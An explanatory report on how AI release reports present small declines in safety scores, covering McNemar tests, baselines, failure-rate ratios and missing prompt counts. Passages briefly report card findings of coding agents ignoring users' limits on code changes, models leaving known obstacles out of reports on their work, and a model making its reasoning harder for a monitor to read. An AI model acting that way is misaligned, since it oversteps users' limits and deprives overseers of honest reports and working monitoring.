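# How AI model release reports treat small declines in safety categories

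## What does a release report measure, category by category?

When an AI company releases a new language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it usually publishes a safety report with it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, call this report a system card. Google calls its shorter version a model card. OpenAI collects its cards on a web page called *Deployment safety*, which describes them as covering how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks the company measures and what it does to improve.

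OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is a fairly typical release report. It has chapters on disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), health questions, factual errors, bias, and skills that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The chapter on disallowed content consists largely of tables, with a column for each model and a row for each safety category. A safety category is one kind of disallowed content or behaviour that OpenAI scores separately. A new model often matches or beats its predecessor in most categories and scores a little worse in some. OpenAI most often describes these declines as "not statistically significant".

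The main table in that card has eight rows: violent illicit behaviour, nonviolent illicit behaviour, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. A second, shorter table covers prompts that combine text with an image. Company policy defines the rows more narrowly than their labels suggest. "Gore", for example, covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content, while a request for help with an attack counts as violent illicit behaviour. The rows also change over time, as they did in this card, where OpenAI merged its former "harassment" row into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore".

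### From a prompt to a score

Every score starts with a set of test prompts for one category. Each prompt is usually a whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the conversations cover several languages and contain multiple rounds of user messages and answers. The model being tested writes the next answer in the conversation.

OpenAI runs this test without system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model, such as a filter on its outputs. Some of the unsafe answers counted in the score would therefore never reach a user of the finished product. The score also depends on the model's settings. For the August 2026 update of its ChatGPT models, described in *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran all safety tests at the lowest available reasoning setting, because most use of the models is at that setting.

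A second language model, the grader, then checks the answer against OpenAI's policy for the category and labels it safe if it contains nothing the policy disallows. OpenAI long called this measure "not_unsafe". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed it the "safe completion rate", and the check now covers the model's actions as well as its words, since newer models can operate software for a user.

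Graders label each answer only as breaking the policy or not, so the score doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. A mildly suggestive paragraph and an explicit one each count as one failure if both break the policy. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, and a model that refused every request would score perfectly. For that reason, OpenAI separately measures how often Astra refuses legitimate requests. Graders also mislabel some answers, which can change a score even when the model hasn't changed.

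The last step is to average the grader's labels. If a category has *n* prompts and the grader labels *k* of the answers safe, the safe-response rate is *k*/*n* and the failure rate is 1 − *k*/*n*. For example, 982 safe answers to 1,000 prompts would give a score of 0.982 and a failure rate of 1.8%. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and steers it according to the model's replies. The score for these tests is the share of all the model's messages that break no policy.

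A score of 0.982 means little unless it is compared with the score of an earlier model, the baseline. The baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant was GPT-5.3 Instant, because OpenAI never made a GPT-5.4 Instant. The choice of baseline can affect whether a category appears to have improved. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.878 on the text prompts about self-harm, which is slightly below GPT-5.3 Instant (0.884), well below GPT-5.2 Instant (0.936) and above GPT-5.1 Instant (0.836).

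The two scores also have to come from the same table. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of the older models, so these figures can differ from those it published at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

### Why the prompts are hard on purpose

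OpenAI used to publish results on what it called its Standard evaluation. By August 2025 its recent models answered nearly all of those prompts safely, and OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". Testers call such a set saturated. If the old model passes 998 of 1,000 prompts, a better successor can pass at most two more. A slight decline may also go undetected, because a slightly weaker model can still pass prompts this easy.

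The replacement is a set of challenging prompts that OpenAI calls its Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, using conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these conversations as closer to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad behaviour by a past model, so the model under test passes only if it breaks with that pattern.

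The failure rate on such a set of hard prompts is very different from the rate users encounter, and every recent OpenAI card warns against confusing the two. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) allows a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the harassment prompts, so 17.8% of its answers broke the policy. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final answer in past conversations with the previous model, then labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be flagged as potentially violating the harassment policy. The failure rate on the hard prompts is about 320 times as high (own calculation). Neither figure includes the effect of safeguards outside the model. OpenAI called the estimate experimental and sometimes significantly biased, so the multiple indicates only an order of magnitude.

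A reader also can't apply that multiple to other categories. How much a one-point fall on the hard prompts adds to failures in ordinary use depends on how many ordinary conversations resemble those prompts, which the score doesn't measure.

The way OpenAI selects prompts also favors newer models in some comparisons. In October 2025 it introduced two new prompt sets, for mental health and for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot), and ran them on two versions of its default ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the mental-health score rose from 0.273 for the August version to 0.926 for the October version, and the emotional-reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October version, and much of the gain is probably real. But existing models will score poorly on a set that collects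 their mistakes, and a successor could score higher just by making different ones. OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in the Astra card's jailbreak tests, where it calls the older models' lower scores "expected" because the prompts came from attacks designed to break earlier models.

When the prompts come from the mistakes of earlier models, including the baseline, the comparison favours the new model, so a lower score for the new model deserves more attention. These prompts may also include few situations in which only the new model fails, so the comparison could miss such failures.

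### Two ways to state one change

On self-harm prompts that include an image, where scores are still close to the maximum, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.993 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.982. The change sounds negligible as a 1.1-percentage-point drop in the safe-response rate, but alarming as a rise in the failure rate from 0.7% to 1.8%, about 2.6 times as high. Both descriptions are correct, and on 1,000 prompts they would mean 18 unsafe answers instead of 7.

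A few rows from the GPT-5.5 Instant card show that the two measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. OpenAI publishes only the scores; the other figures were calculated from them for this report.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in percentage points | Failure rate | New failure rate ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, with image | 0.993 | 0.982 | −1.1 | 0.7% → 1.8% | 2.6 |
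| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | 13.3% → 29.7% | 2.2 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | 9.6% → 17.3% | 1.8 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | 14.3% → 19.4% | 1.4 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | 0% → 5.7% | undefined |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | 7.3% → 4.3% | 0.6 |

The score for gore fell by fifteen times as many points as the score for self-harm with images, but the failure rate for gore grew by a smaller factor because it was already high. The factor for extremism can't be calculated because the older model had no failures in that category.

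Rounding can also make ratios of small failure rates unreliable. In the GPT-5.5 card, the image score for self-harm fell from 0.999 to 0.987. As printed, these scores imply a thirteenfold rise in the failure rate, from 0.1% to 1.3%. But a printed 0.999 can stand for anything between 0.9985 and 0.9995. With both scores rounded this way, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 27 (own calculation). For the fall from 0.993 to 0.982, the same calculation gives a tolerable range of 2.3 to 2.8.

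Changes in the test between cards are a bigger problem than rounding. Three months after the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the August update card again reported image scores for the same two models. The self-harm scores were 0.871 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.868 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The fall was therefore only 0.3 points, with the failure rate rising from 12.9% to 13.2%. The August card repeats OpenAI's general warning that its measurements change between cards. The earlier figure of 2.6 comes from one version of one test, so it can't be assumed to describe the models' behaviour at large.

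A fair account gives both the old and new failure rates. Percentage points alone make any change to a nearly perfect score look trivial, and a multiple alone hides how rare the failures were. OpenAI gave both rates when it forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would behave in ordinary conversations. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, or two more unsafe answers in every 10,000.

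### Three claims about a decline

A decline is a lower safety score than the comparison model's. The companies usually write "regression". The word covers only the plainest of three claims that release reports tend to run together:

- the score fell;
- the fall is larger than chance would readily produce;
- the fall matters to users.

Readers can see whether a score fell by comparing two numbers in a table, but it is harder to tell whether chance could have produced the fall. Two equally safe models will rarely score exactly alike, because scores vary somewhat with the choice of prompts and may also vary between runs of the same model on the same prompts. Companies address this with a significance test, which calculates how easily a gap as large as the observed one would arise if the models were equally safe.

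The size of a decline does not by itself determine whether it is statistically significant. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI marked the declines in gore and sexual content as statistically significant. It did not mark the decline in hate, even though the hate score fell by 7.7 points and the sexual content score fell by 5.1.

How much a fall matters to users depends on how often such conversations occur, how harmful the unsafe answers are, and whether another safeguard stops them, none of which the score measures. OpenAI has accepted that some falls are real but argued on several grounds that they matter little. In the GPT-5 card, it reported a significant fall for its fast model, gpt-5-main, on sexually exploitative content. It added that its researchers had read the answers and found that they broke policy but were "low severity". For GPT-5.5 Instant, it pointed to an extra filter meant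 to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. It also called the forecast rise in sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol significant, but judged that it did not materially change the model's overall risk.

In the August 2026 update, the share of safe messages in the long simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous ChatGPT model to 0.901 for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which triples the failure rate (own calculation). OpenAI called the fall significant. It also reported no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm when it tried the model on live users, and said it would investigate the mismatch. Readers need both results because the simulated conversations and the live trial measure different things.

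The claims are easiest to confuse when a report finds no statistically significant change. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI defined "comparable" as "not statistically significantly different". In everyday English the word means that the difference is small, but OpenAI's definition also covers the drop in the extremism score from 1.000 to 0.943. The GPT-5 card goes further and says that three statistically insignificant falls "can be attributed to natural noise", but failing to rule out chance does not show that chance was the cause.

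Under its image table, the GPT-5.5 card states that "Minor regressions are not statistically significant." This sentence makes two of the claims, that scores fell and that the falls could be due to chance. It may also imply the third, because "minor" could describe either the size of the falls or their importance to users. The self-harm score, for example, fell from 0.999 to 0.987, which is only 1.2 percentage points but roughly a thirteenfold rise in failures.

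## How do the companies report a category that got worse?

OpenAI made several changes to how it described declines between November 2025 and November 2026. In the earliest system cards from that period, it named the categories that had got worse and didn't say whether the declines could be due to chance. It later began to mention statistical significance, and in some cards it stopped naming the categories. Google and other companies use their own formats, so the same decline would look different depending on which company reported it.

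### From "light regressions" to "on par"

The GPT-5.1 card of November 2025 has the plainest wording. OpenAI called the two new models' safety performance "comparable" to that of their predecessors, but wrote that GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, showed "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. It also reported a decline on self-harm prompts that include an image, and said it was working to improve all of these areas. OpenAI mentioned statistical confidence only for its small trials on live users, where bad answers are so rare that the estimates vary widely.

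Readers can learn from this wording which categories to check, but not whether the declines are larger than chance would produce. "Light" is OpenAI's own judgement of their size.

By March 2026 the emphasis had moved to the gains. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the text under the main table reports that the model "generally performs on par" with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with statistically significant improvements on nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. It names no declines. There probably were some, because OpenAI printed scores for both models side by side in the GPT-5.5 card seven weeks later, and GPT-5.4 Thinking is the lower of the two in four of the nine categories:

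- violence, 0.877 to 0.831;
- harassment, 0.810 to 0.790;
- sexual content, 0.940 to 0.933;
- violent illicit behaviour, 0.975 to 0.971.

OpenAI retests its older models, so their scores at launch may have differed slightly. Chance may also account for all four declines. Even so, the 4.6-point fall on violence is larger than either of the gains OpenAI singled out, which were 0.7 and 2.6 points in the same table (own calculation).

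In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI again described the new model as "on par" with its predecessor and added that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." Six of the nine scores had fallen. "Most" implies that at least one of those falls was significant, but OpenAI didn't say which. The most likely are extremism, which fell from 1.000 to 0.925, and hate, which fell from 0.943 to 0.868.

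GPT-5.5 also lost both of the gains that OpenAI had called significant in March. The self-harm score had risen from 0.961 to 0.987, then fell to 0.959 with GPT-5.5. The score for nonviolent illicit behaviour had risen from 0.993 to 1.000, then fell back to 0.993. OpenAI reported the 2.6-point rise on self-harm as significant, so readers would want to know about the 2.8-point fall. The fall is not necessarily significant, because significance depends on how many prompts changed from safe to unsafe and how many changed the other way, and the scores show only the net change. But OpenAI evidently had the test results and could have listed them.

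OpenAI explained in a footnote that the lower hate score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and that its policy allows such translations. The table still shows 0.868 with no corrected figure, so readers can't tell whether a smaller decline would remain without those prompts.

The card for GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI published in May, is the most useful of the series in this respect. OpenAI named its significance test and marked each significant change, so readers can tell which declines were statistically significant.

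### What "comparable" covers

In August, OpenAI defined "comparably" in the running text. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol performed "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to the previous ChatGPT model in every category except gore and sexual content. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, also performed comparably "with the exception of gore".

Of the two exceptions for gore, Sol's score fell from 0.827 to 0.765, while Luna's rose to 0.865. A reader who skipped the table would probably take both as declines, because OpenAI describes extra safeguards immediately after mentioning them.

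OpenAI used a vaguer phrase for the image tests in the same card. Luna's score on extremism fell from 0.982 to 0.930, so its failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.8% to 7.0% (own calculation). OpenAI called this "a minor regression" with "low statistical significance". It had used almost the same words in the GPT-5.4 card for a decline on erotic content with images. A significance test normally has a cutoff that the company chooses beforehand, so "low" significance could mean that the fall just passed the cutoff or that it missed. For Sol, OpenAI said that the image tests showed no significant difference, which suggests that Luna's result was at least borderline.

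Sol's scores fell in all four image categories: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI summarized the model as "on par". In the card's new tests for users under 18, OpenAI credited the two models with "gains" on age-restricted goods and sexual content, then reported in the next sentence that it had observed no statistically significant differences. On this evidence, OpenAI sometimes calls a statistically insignificant rise a gain but treats an insignificant fall as no change.

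The statement about users under 18 is also hard to reconcile with the table below it. On prompts about eating disorders, the score rose from 0.635 for the previous ChatGPT model to 0.808 for Sol. Another version of GPT-5.5 Instant in the same row scored 0.637. If each model answered each prompt once, scores of 0.635 and 0.637 are both possible only with more than 330 prompts (own calculation). With that many prompts, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a 17-point rise. OpenAI may have meant that it found no significant *declines*, or it may have averaged repeated answers over a much smaller set of prompts. Readers can't tell, because the card doesn't state how many prompts the test used.

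A company can also publish a lower score without commenting on it. In the long simulated conversations about self-harm, where OpenAI reported Sol's significant decline, Luna scored 5.6 points below the same predecessor (own calculation). OpenAI discusses only Sol under that heading.

OpenAI asked readers to treat its jailbreak results, "including regressions when compared to previous models", as "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. This warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to the improvements and to OpenAI's statement that both models "perform comparably to recent predecessors".

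### The GPT-6 cards

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported results "on par with or better than" those of GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. One image category had declined, and this time OpenAI named it, writing that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Earlier in the same sentence, OpenAI wrote that performance on the image tests had "generally improved", without saying whether any of the improvements were statistically significant.

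In the card's opening summary, OpenAI called Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and "significantly more robust to jailbreaks". Like "comparable", "significantly" has different everyday and statistical meanings, and readers have to guess which one OpenAI means.

In the Astra card, OpenAI improved the format by printing a 95% confidence interval beside each score for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The interval shows how precise a score is by giving the range of true values that the data do not rule out. OpenAI reported no such intervals for the main safety categories.

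OpenAI was also direct about a decline it considered important. Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a second system reads that reasoning for signs of misconduct. One of the seven points in the opening summary is that this kind of monitoring works less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported, without appealing to significance, that Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

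OpenAI kept the main layout through October. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is an update dated 7 October, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Both have separate sections for challenging prompts, users under 18 and images, as well as a section on a test called MentalHealthBench.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, and its summary states declines openly. The blogger thezvi quoted the main points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted what the two new models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". It also reported that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. These statements are more informative than "on par" because they identify each decline and, for jailbreaks, describe OpenAI's response.

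thezvi welcomed the plain reporting of the jailbreak result. He was less satisfied with the tests of whether the models can speed up AI research, where he wanted "more curiosity around the places where scores regressed", since OpenAI ought to have some idea of the cause. The same complaint applies to most of the safety tables. The footnote on translation requests in the GPT-5.5 card is a rare case in which OpenAI traced a lower category score to particular prompts and told readers what they were.

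### Which earlier model?

OpenAI often has several earlier models it could use as the baseline. In the GPT-5.1 card, GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August 2025 version of its predecessor in every category. It did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI reported both comparisons, so readers could see that the new model had lost part of a recent improvement.

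The August 2026 card is a more detailed case. Its main table has columns for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant: the original, a May update and a June update. OpenAI used the June update as its baseline. ChatGPT users had that version at the time, so the comparison shows what would change for them. It was also the less flattering choice for the two categories with significant declines.

| Category | Original GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update (baseline) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
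|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |

If OpenAI had compared Sol with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, it would have reported gains of 16.1 points on gore and 7.8 points on sexual content (own calculation) instead of declines. This suggests that OpenAI didn't choose its baseline to make the new model look good.

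Even with a fair baseline, comparing a model only with the previous version can miss a larger decline. In the row on sexual content involving minors, Sol scored 1.7 points below the June update, a difference OpenAI counted as comparable. But the June update had scored 5.2 points below the May update. Over the two steps, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 7.8% (own calculation). OpenAI tested only the last step in this card, so its verdict of "comparable" doesn't cover the full decline.

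Small declines can add up in this way whenever each model is compared only with the one before it. If five updates in a row each lost two points, and each loss was too small for the test to detect, the last model would be ten points below the starting point with no significant decline ever recorded. OpenAI now releases models fast enough for this to matter. It released Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, updated Sol and Luna on 7 October, and released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's safety page also lists another Luna update dated 29 October, and GPT-6.2 came less than three weeks after that. A second baseline that stays fixed for a year would reveal a slow decline if OpenAI reran the old model on the current tests.

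The baseline can also differ from table to table within one card. In August, OpenAI compared the safety categories with the June update but reported the health scores as gains over GPT-5.5 Instant, with no column for either update. Another table covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It includes the May update but not the June one, and it has no column for Luna, although the text below it describes both new models as "on-par" with earlier ones.

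A decline can also disappear from one card to the next. In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 7.7 points below GPT-5.3 Instant in the hate category. In the August card, both models scored 1.000, and the card doesn't explain the change.

### Google, Anthropic and xAI

Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) gives no safety scores, only differences from Gemini 3 Pro: +0.10% for text, +0.11% for multilingual prompts and −0.33% for images. Google labels the text and multilingual figures "non-egregious" and concludes that the new model outperforms the old one on safety.

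Google counts violations, so a plus sign in its table means more unsafe answers, the opposite of what it means in OpenAI's tables. The label "non-egregious" fits this reading because it makes sense only as a description of added failures. Text and multilingual safety therefore got slightly worse, and image safety improved. Google shows the direction by colour, which disappears when someone copies the table as plain text.

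Google also leaves out the two rates behind each difference, so readers can't tell whether the rise of 0.10 percentage points doubled a very low violation rate or barely changed a high one. In 2025 Google used the same format to report much larger declines of 4.1% on text and 9.6% on images for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so readers can at least tell a large change from a small one.

Google describes the failures as "non-egregious," a statement about severity that OpenAI's category tables lack. The description is based on Google's own manual review, and readers cannot check it from the card.

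Anthropic's system cards from 2025 come closer to ordinary scientific practice. They print a margin of error beside the share of harmless answers, so readers can compare a fall with the uncertainty in the scores. A fall can be significant even if the two scores' ranges overlap. For example, if each score has a margin of 0.3 points and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 0.42 points (own calculation), so a fall of 0.5 points would be significant.

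xAI, the company behind the Grok models, rounded its rates to two decimals in its 2025 cards. At that precision, the true failure rate could nearly triple between two models, from 0.5% to just under 1.5%, while the printed figure stayed at 0.01 (own calculation).

The table below compares what the cards disclose about their main safety categories.

| Card | Number of prompts | Confidence intervals | Named test | Declining categories | Baseline |
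|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | No | No | No | Named in the text | Named; two for Instant |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | No | No | No | Only erotic content with images | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | No | No | No | Significant ones not named | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | No | No | Yes | Significant ones marked | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 update (August 2026) | No | No | No | Exceptions named, direction not always clear | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update |
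| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | Only for fixed jailbreak prompts | No | Hate with images | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | No | No | No | Shown by sign and colour | Gemini 3 Pro |

### More detail for other tests

OpenAI publishes the number of test items for other evaluations. The GPT-5.4 card lists 5,000 conversations for its health test, over 600 prompts for its gender stereotype test, and over 13,000 tasks for a test of how well the model can control its written reasoning. OpenAI therefore chose to leave these numbers out of the tables for hate, self-harm and the other safety categories. Readers need them most there, because a five-point fall is much stronger evidence of a real decline on 5,000 prompts than on 50.

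The GPT-5.5 card gives a good example of fuller reporting in its chapter on coding agents, which are versions of the model that write and change software on their own. OpenAI took past coding sessions by its own staff, had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue them from the same point, and used an automated monitor to rate any misconduct from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories. OpenAI then described some of the behaviours that had increased by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on code changes, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

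It also reported how serious the misconduct was. Nearly all of it had a low rating, 0.01% of cases reached level 3 for both models, and none reached level 4. Readers of that chapter learn what got worse, whether chance is a likely explanation, and how much harm was at stake. The same card's table of safety categories shows a 7.5-point fall in the extremism score without any of this information.

OpenAI has also withdrawn tests after a decline. In the GPT-5.4 card, it reported "substantial regressions" on two tests of whether a monitor can detect misconduct from the model's written reasoning. Staff read the cases the monitor got wrong and concluded that much of the fall probably came from flaws in the tests, including a mismatch between what the monitor flagged and what the answer grader counted as misconduct. OpenAI said it would drop both tests until it had better versions, and confirmed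 in the GPT-5.5 card that it had dropped them.

The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI gave its reasons at length. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not fully rule out a different explanation for one of the two declines. The next card did not include a repaired test, so readers could not see from it whether that decline had continued.

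## What does "not statistically significant" mean for one category?

The significance test that OpenAI named in the GPT-5.5 Instant card is an exact paired McNemar test. Six of the eight text categories had declined, and OpenAI put an asterisk beside the two significant declines, gore and sexual content. The other four have none:

- extremism, 1.000 to 0.943;
- hate, 0.904 to 0.827;
- sexual content involving minors, 0.845 to 0.810;
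- self-harm, 0.884 to 0.878.

A missing asterisk may mean that the new model is about as safe as the old one, or that OpenAI used too few prompts to detect a difference. OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts in the card, but readers can infer a good deal from the scores.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the two models are equally likely to give an unsafe answer to prompts of this kind. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. Researchers call a result significant when the p-value falls below a cutoff chosen beforehand, usually 0.05.

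The 5% cutoff is a convention. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), who developed a McNemar test for language models at Amazon, write in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that 5% has no deeper meaning. They warn that a model that narrowly passes may still have become slightly worse.

A p-value of 0.25 means that two equally safe models would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in four. People often misread it as a 25% probability that the models are equally safe, but the calculation can't give that probability because it assumes from the start that they are.

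A test can raise a false alarm when the models are equally safe, or it can miss a real decline. The cutoff limits how often false alarms happen. Power is the chance that the test will detect a real decline of a given size, and it depends mainly on the number of prompts. A company that used ten prompts per category would miss nearly every decline, and could truthfully report that none of them was statistically significant.

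### A coin toss for each disagreement

Both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores are not independent. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar devised a way to compare two such scores by looking only at the cases where the two results differ.

On each prompt, both models answer safely, both fail, or only one fails. If only the new model fails on *b* of the category's *n* prompts and only the old model fails on *c*, the score falls by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The test leaves out the prompts that both models pass or both fail, because they provide no evidence about which model is safer.

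The remaining *b* + *c* prompts are the discordant ones. If the models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is as likely to count against one as against the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the chance that *b* + *c* tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the observed split:

p = 2 × (the probability of at least max(*b*, *c*) heads in *b* + *c* tosses)

The formula has a factor of two because the test covers a change in either direction. If the result is more than 1, the p-value is set to 1.

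Suppose the old and new models get different results on ten prompts, and the new model does worse on eight of them. The chance of eight or more heads in ten fair coin tosses is 56/1,024. The two-sided p-value is double that, or 0.11, so the result isn't significant at the 0.05 level. A split of nine to one gives 0.02, which is significant. With 100 such prompts, a split of 61 to 39 is enough. With five or fewer, no split can be significant, because even five to none gives 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625 (own calculation).

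The test is called "exact" because its p-value comes directly from these coin-toss probabilities. McNemar used an approximation that works well only when there are many discordant prompts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which tests how well language models classify scanned documents, uses the exact version because several of its discordant counts are small.

Two runs of the same unchanged model normally disagree on some items. Kübler and colleagues ran a model twice on 25,282 questions, and 1.3% of the individual scores changed, although overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. These changes can be much more noticeable on a small test. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It changed its verdict on seven of them, but the number it rejected only fell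 from nine to eight.

A large number of discordant prompts therefore doesn't indicate a decline. Kübler and colleagues also tested versions of a model that used less precise arithmetic to save computing costs, and two of these each disagreed with the original on about 9% of the questions. For one version, roughly 1,100 answers got worse and about as many got better, so the difference was not statistically significant. For the other, about 1,240 got worse and 1,040 got better (own calculation from their percentages). Its accuracy had fallen by only 0.8 points, but the p-value was below 0.0001.

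### Three failures in 53 prompts

The extremism scores in the table limit how many prompts the test could have used. If each model answers each prompt once, its score is the number of safe answers divided by the number of prompts. GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.943 fits 2 failures in 35 prompts, 3 in 53, 4 in 70 and various larger combinations. GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.981 in the same row rules out most of these. The smallest set that fits both scores has 53 prompts (own calculation).

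On that reading, GPT-5.5 Instant failed three prompts and GPT-5.3 Instant failed none, so *b* is 3 and *c* is 0. The p-value is 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, well above the cutoff, so OpenAI would have had no reason to add an asterisk.

The next set sizes that fit the row are 105 and 106 prompts, and either would mean six failures. The p-value would be 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031, and OpenAI would have marked the decline with an asterisk. The missing asterisk is therefore some further evidence that the set had 53 prompts. The same fall of 5.7 points could appear in the card as "comparable" or as a significant decline, depending only on how many prompts OpenAI had written.

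This inference assumes that each model answered each prompt once, that OpenAI used the same prompts for every model, and that it used a two-sided test with a 5% cutoff and no correction for testing several categories at once. If OpenAI averaged several answers to each prompt, the number of prompts can't be worked out from the decimals.

Readers also can't assume that a prompt set stays the same size from card to card. In the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI reported an extremism score of 0.989. That score fits one failure in 87 to 95 prompts, but no number of failures in 53 prompts would produce it. The extremism score of 0.925 in the April card for GPT-5.5 does fit 53 prompts, with four failures. The p-value would then be 0.125, so the 7.5-point fall in that card may not have been significant either (own calculation).

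Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticized a similar omission in the GPT-6 Astra card. They told Fortune (2026) that the card barely explains OpenAI's internal test for factual errors and "doesn't even include the number of test items."

### What the missing asterisk leaves open

The older model may sometimes fail even though it passed all 53 prompts. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance that it passes *n* prompts in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, so a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is still plausible after *n* trials with no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

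For 53 prompts, 3/*n* is 5.7%, which happens to equal GPT-5.5 Instant's observed failure rate. GPT-5.3 Instant could therefore have had the same underlying failure rate and scored better by chance. But the new model could also be much worse than its score suggests. A 95% confidence interval for the change is much more informative than the word "comparable", and it runs from an improvement of about 2 points to a decline of about 15 (own calculation, using a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe that suits small samples).

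The usual formula for error bars would be misleading here. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that these error bars are usually too narrow. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

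The extremism row shows both of the problems with the standard formula that Bowyer and colleagues describe. The formula gives the old model's perfect score an interval of zero width, which implies that a test of 53 prompts leaves no uncertainty. It gives the new model's failure rate an interval from −0.6% to 11.9%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, puts the new model's failure rate between 1.9% and 15.4% (own calculation).

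Bowyer and colleagues also argue that researchers should treat the parts of a large test separately. OpenAI may have used thousands of prompts across all its categories, but only the extremism prompts reduce the uncertainty about extremism.

Bayesian methods can estimate how likely it is that the new model is worse, which people often wrongly expect a p-value to show. These methods require an assumption about what was plausible before the test. Suppose every possible split of the discordant prompts (those that only one of the two models failed), from all against the new model to all against the old, seemed equally likely. If there are three such prompts and all go against the new model, the probability that it is the worse of the two is 15/16, or about 94% (own calculation). Someone who expected successive models to be nearly identical would get a lower figure. But on most reasonable starting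 assumptions, the same three failures that give a p-value of 0.25 make a decline more likely than not.

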